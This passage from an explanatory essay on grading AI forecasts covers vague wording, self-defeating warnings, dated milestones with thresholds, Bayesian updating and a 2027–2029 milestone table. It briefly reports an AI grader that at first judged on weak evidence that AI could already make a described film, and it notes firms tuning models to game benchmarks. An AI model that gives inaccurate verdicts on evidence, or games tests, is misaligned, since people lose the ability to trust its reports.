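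Forecasts about jobs are the least tested. Few forecasts of job losses have had both a date and a number, and Amodei's runs until 2030. The forecasts that have failed so far show that some people expected losses too soon, but they don't show how the remaining ones will do.

### What distorts the grades

When forecasters grade their own predictions, partial successes leave the most room for judgement. For its 2025 predictions, the State of AI team recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. The team publishes a reason for each verdict, so readers can regrade the predictions themselves.

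AI graders can accept weak evidence. Cotra used Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol to help score her predictions. Fable at first judged that AI could already make the four-minute film she had described, but when she asked for examples, the two models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. Readers of an AI-assisted scorecard should open a few of the sources behind its verdicts. The Situational Awareness scorecards need particular care because Claude assessed predictions about an industry in which its maker is a leading company.

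Vague wording lets a forecaster and a critic both claim to be right. Aschenbrenner's forecast that "open source fades" was wrong if it means free models become unimportant, but right if it means the very best models stay private. The mid-2026 grader chose the first meaning because Aschenbrenner's argument for guarding AI secrets depends on it, and admitted that this choice affected the verdict.

Anthropic has officially predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but its author had to define the prediction more precisely before giving it a probability of about 6%. Anthropic has a financial interest in the prediction, and a loose definition would make it easier for the company to claim success, so it helps to settle what would count before the date arrives.

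Even precise measures can make AI progress look faster than it is. Cotra notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. For example, a maths problem with one right answer is easier to specify than the job of planning a wedding, where guests may change their plans.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Some forecasts help bring about what they predict. Investors who believe that AI revenue will grow rapidly lend AI companies money to buy the chips they need to earn it. The Citrini essay may have helped push share prices down. Benchmark forecasts can also have this effect, because a published forecast gives companies another target to beat. Some AI Digest respondents expected high SWE-bench scores because AI companies train their models specifically to do well on the benchmark.

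A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, and in November he and his colleagues called for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of automating AI research by 2028 if nobody intervenes, and no chance if governments impose a pause. With a 20% chance of a pause, the overall probability of automation is 48%. If the warning raises the chance of a pause to 50%, that probability falls to 30%, and the forecaster is more likely to look wrong because people acted on the warning.

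The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, but that condition could also excuse a forecast that was simply wrong. The forecast clearly wouldn't apply after a one-year international pause, but it should still apply if a company delays one model by a few weeks. Between those cases, whether it applies depends on what the team means by "substantial", and a definition given now would be more convincing than one given after a missed date.

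## Turning a scenario into dated milestones

Readers can avoid most arguments about how to grade a scenario by turning it into dated milestones before the results arrive. Here is an invented forecast: "By the end of 2029 AI does half of routine office work, the largest training run uses 100 times today's compute, and a chip company is worth $10 trillion."

### Split the forecast into separate claims

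The sentence contains three predictions, and any of them could come true without the others. A chip company could be worth $10 trillion because scientists and advertisers buy a lot of AI, while claims clerks work as before. Training runs could grow 100-fold and produce models that offices take a decade to adopt. Each prediction therefore needs its own probability and score.

The forecaster also has to specify which stage the claim about office work refers to. "Does" suggests that employers have handed the work over, so the measure should track deployment.

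### Give each claim a measure, a source, a date and a threshold

| Claim | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | AI does half of routine office work | Bookkeeping, payroll, data-entry and insurance-claims clerks' share of US jobs is at least 40% lower in May 2029 than in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of occupations |
| Compute | The largest training run uses 100 times today's compute | A model published by 31 December 2029 took at least 5 × 10²⁸ operations to train, according to its developer or, failing that, Epoch AI |
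| Chip company | A chip company is worth $10 trillion | A company that gets most of its revenue from chips has a market capitalisation of at least $10 trillion at the close of the last trading day of 2029 |

No agency measures how much office work AI does, so the usable version of the milestone counts clerks' jobs. Its threshold is a 40% fall because, if AI does half of the work and lower prices increase the total amount of work by 20%, employers still need 60% of the clerks. Measuring clerks' share of all jobs removes much of the effect of a recession, but the share could also fall because employers move the jobs abroad.

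Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a set of open forecasts by users of a prediction website, relies on the same survey. If the government reclassifies an occupation, Metaculus converts the new figures back to the 2025 categories. To separate AI from other causes, Metaculus also asks for forecasts that assume AI stops improving on benchmarks. On 5 December 2026, the median forecast was that US employment would be 0.9% lower in 2030 than in 2025, or 0.9% higher if AI stagnated. Some people answered only one of the two questions, so the gap is only a rough estimate of AI's effect.

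The threshold in the compute claim depends on what "today's compute" means. A hundred times the training compute of Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate, is 5 × 10²⁸ operations, while a hundred times Nesov's estimate for 2026 is 1.3 × 10²⁹. Nesov's projection implies about 4.4 × 10²⁸ for 2029, which almost reaches the lower threshold but is only a third of the higher one.

A good forecasting question about compute also needs rules for missing information. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) covers training runs of 10²⁷ operations before June 2027. A developer's statement takes precedence over Epoch AI's estimate. If the developer reveals nothing, the organisers wait for Epoch AI's estimate, or consult experts if Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates.

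The Nvidia milestone has to specify whether the company must be worth $10 trillion on the deadline or only close above that value once before it. The volatility calculation that gave Nvidia a 10% chance of being worth $10 trillion at the end of 2030 gives it about a 7% chance at the end of 2029. The chance of at least one close above $10 trillion before then is about 14%.

A precise question can also differ from the claim it is based on. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars around 2028. The prediction market *$100B AI training cluster before 2029?* is based on this forecast, and its rules subtract depreciation and count only computers networked together to train one model. In July 2025 traders gave "yes" an 83% chance. But a $100 billion cluster would settle the question as "yes" and still fall short of the hundreds of billions Aschenbrenner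 expected.

### Set a starting probability

For office work, the clerks' share would have to fall by about 12% a year for four years. Photographic process workers, whom one Metaculus forecaster mentions, declined that fast. Their number halved between 2010 and 2015, after digital cameras had made their technology obsolete. Telephone operators, bank tellers, bookkeeping clerks, call centre workers and young software developers all declined more slowly. With one such decline in six cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 25%. That is too high, since people study these groups because technology affected them, and four occupations together will rarely shrink as fast as the worst-hit one.

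A starting probability of 10% seems reasonable, and may be too high. Metaculus forecasters give only a one-in-four chance that the number of US software developers will be at least 22% lower in 2030 than in 2025. The government survey also pools three years of answers, so a sudden fall would show up late.

The compute claim starts at a probability of about 50%. Training runs would have to grow 3.4-fold a year from Nesov's estimate for 2026 to reach 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 2029. They have grown fivefold a year since 2020, but limits on power, text and the length of runs will probably slow that growth. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that data-centre campuses of one to five gigawatts could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations, so reaching the threshold is physically plausible.

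The chip-company claim starts at 8%, which is Nvidia's 7% plus a little for its competitors. Multiplying the three starting probabilities gives 0.4%, but that treats related claims as independent. If the compute claim has an 80% chance given the office-work claim, and the chip claim has a 35% chance given both, the full forecast has a probability of about 3%.

### Choose milestones that the two sides predict differently

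A milestone is useful if its result would change the estimate. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts to find such questions about AI risk and arrange them in simple networks of probabilities. A reader can do a small version of this by estimating how likely a milestone is if the final claim is true and if it is false.

A good way to choose milestones is to start with what people dispute. On AI and work, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) identifies disputes including whether hallucinations and the difficulty of reorganising firms will significantly slow adoption, and how quickly AI will create new jobs. Milestones about adoption and employment address these disputes more directly than another test score would.

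Reaching a milestone that both sides expected doesn't show which side was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which experts expected the world's very large data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, superforecasters expected 86 and the public 83. The same groups disagree far more about when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecasts are 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The date AI reaches the software milestone can therefore show which group was closer, but data-centre capacity probably can't.

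Embarrassing failures by AI are also poor evidence. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two teams agree that AI may still fail at ordinary tasks at the end of the decade, so a chatbot that books the wrong flight in 2028 would be consistent with either view.

Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for reconsidering plans that assume slow progress: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither is precise enough yet. The project trigger could be made more precise by requiring a public model to finish, without help, at least half of 50 real projects that each took a skilled person 80 hours or more. "Half of AI research" is harder to measure, because a company could count code, experiments or decisions about what to try next, and only the company has the data.

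Sarma and colleagues themselves warn against using such indicators to trigger a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and crossed other remarkable thresholds without much change in policy. This is a good reason not to commit to an action in advance, but a reader can still commit to revising a probability.

Suppose AI has a 90% chance of meeting the project trigger if the office-work claim is true, and a 50% chance if the claim is false, because capable models can exist long before offices adopt them. Meeting the trigger would then raise the estimate for the office-work claim only from 10% to 17%.

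### Decide in advance how each result will change the estimate

The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

For office work, a good early milestone is that clerks' share of jobs is at least 10% lower in May 2027 than in May 2025, which is roughly the pace at which telephone operators disappeared. Suppose the chance of reaching this milestone is 60% if the final claim is true, since much of the fall could come later, and 20% if the claim is false. Reaching it is then three times more likely if the claim is true, so it would triple the claim's odds and raise its estimated probability from 10% to 25%.

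Missing the milestone must also change the estimate. A miss has a 40% chance if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false, so it halves the odds from 1 to 9 (10%) to 1 to 18 (about 5%). The overall chance of hitting the milestone is 24%, and the two possible new estimates, weighted by their chances, average exactly 10%, the original estimate. If both results would raise the estimate, the reader has made a mistake.

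| Claim | Early milestone | Chance if claim is true | Chance if claim is false | Starting estimate | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Clerks' share of jobs at least 10% lower in May 2027 | 60% | 20% | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| Compute | Training run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations by the end of 2028 | 80% | 25% | 50% | 76% | 21% |
| Chip company | Nvidia earns $400 billion in the year to January 2028 | 85% | 35% | 8% | 17% | 2% |

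The chances in the third and fourth columns are judgments. Writing them down lets other people dispute them before anyone knows the result.

Related milestones are easy to count twice. Suppose job adverts for clerks also fall sharply, and that such a fall is three times as likely if the office-work claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by three again would raise the estimate from 25% to 50%. But employers who cut clerks' jobs also advertise fewer of them, whatever the reason for the cuts. Once employment has fallen, adverts might have a 95% chance of falling sharply if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false. The estimate should then rise only from 25% to 26%.

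### Common mistakes

Tests stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% when the test came out in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts' scores. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so the test hardly distinguishes between them.

This can happen before a forecast is published. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A milestone should use a test with many more problems and name who will choose a replacement test if models master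 it.

Companies can also game a test. Meta entered a public ranking with a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation and that differed substantially from the one it released. Keeping test questions private and counting only publicly available models both make gaming harder.

Forecasters who don't set a threshold in advance can choose one after seeing the outcome. One of the open predictions in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." An earlier one said that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on "a major leaderboard". The team counted it as a hit because a Chinese model ranked first for web development, though they noted that this was not an overall lead. They could have counted it as a miss by choosing a different ranking.

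Sceptics need fixed thresholds too. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. Naming such a result in advance is admirable, but that period ends this month, and people could easily disagree about whether an assistant is "fairly general-purpose".

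Stock prices don't prove what AI can do, so even if a chip company reached a market value of $10 trillion, the claim about office work would still need its own evidence. The Miami Herald reported that traders on the prediction market Kalshi were betting that the price of Nvidia's flagship chip had peaked. A fall in chip prices would also be ambiguous, because it could come from weak demand, new factories or better competitors.

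Finally, missing data doesn't show that a milestone was missed. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find that a model had used at least 10²⁶ operations before 2026. Forecasters gave it a 90% chance. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the order that required developers to report such models. The next month xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists as the first model estimated to have passed that level. Recording the annulled question as a failed forecast would have wrongly suggested that no model had used that much compute.

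### Ten milestones for 2027–2029

The table's figures for rapid change come mostly from AI 2027 and from extending recent trends. Narayanan and Kapoor have not published numbers like these, so the figures for gradual change are estimates that fit their argument, and they might reject some. The expert forecast of work hours comes from *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*.

| Date | Milestone | Rapid change | Gradual change | Open public forecast |
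|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | Clerks' share of US jobs, compared with May 2025 | At least 10% lower | Less than 5% lower | – |
| 2027 | US work hours in which people use generative AI | Above 15% | Below 10% | Experts: 8% |
| 2027 | Capital spending of the five largest cloud companies | About 70% above 2026 | Less than 20% above 2026 | – |
| Year to January 2028 | Nvidia's profit | Above $400 billion | Below $260 billion | – |
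| May 2028 | US workers who use AI every day | Above 45% | Below 25% | Metaculus: about 30%, on the way to 52% in 2030 |
| 2028 | Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Above $500 billion | Below $250 billion | – |
| End of 2028 | Largest published training run | At least 2 × 10²⁸ operations | Below 10²⁸ | – |
| End of 2028 | AI finishes half of 80-hour software projects alone | Yes, probably in 2027 | Possibly, with little effect on most jobs | – |
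| End of 2028 | AI does more than half of AI research, measured in staff hours and checked by outsiders | Yes | No | – |
| 2027–2029 | Average yearly growth in US output per hour | Above 3.5% | 1.5–2.5% | Metaculus: 2.9% from 2025 to 2030 |

(The 30% for daily AI use assumes an S-curve from 15% in May 2026 to Metaculus' median for 2030.)

A result between the two columns should leave an estimate roughly where it was. For example, productivity growth of 2.9% a year, which Metaculus' median implies, would not strongly support either side.

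The table contains fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence because some milestones are closely related. Cloud companies' capital spending pays for Nvidia's chips, and those chips make the largest training runs possible, so these three milestones will tend to be met or missed together. Daily use of AI and the share of work hours overlap almost completely. Sarma and colleagues rate compute and investment among the most robust signals of where AI is heading, but those milestones are the least informative about office jobs.

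By spring 2028 a reader should have the figures for capital spending, Nvidia's profit and clerks' jobs. If spending has risen by 70% and Nvidia has earned $400 billion, but the clerks' share of jobs has barely changed, the compute and chip claims become more likely and the probability of the office-work claim falls to about 5%. The full forecast includes the office-work claim, so it can't be more likely than that.
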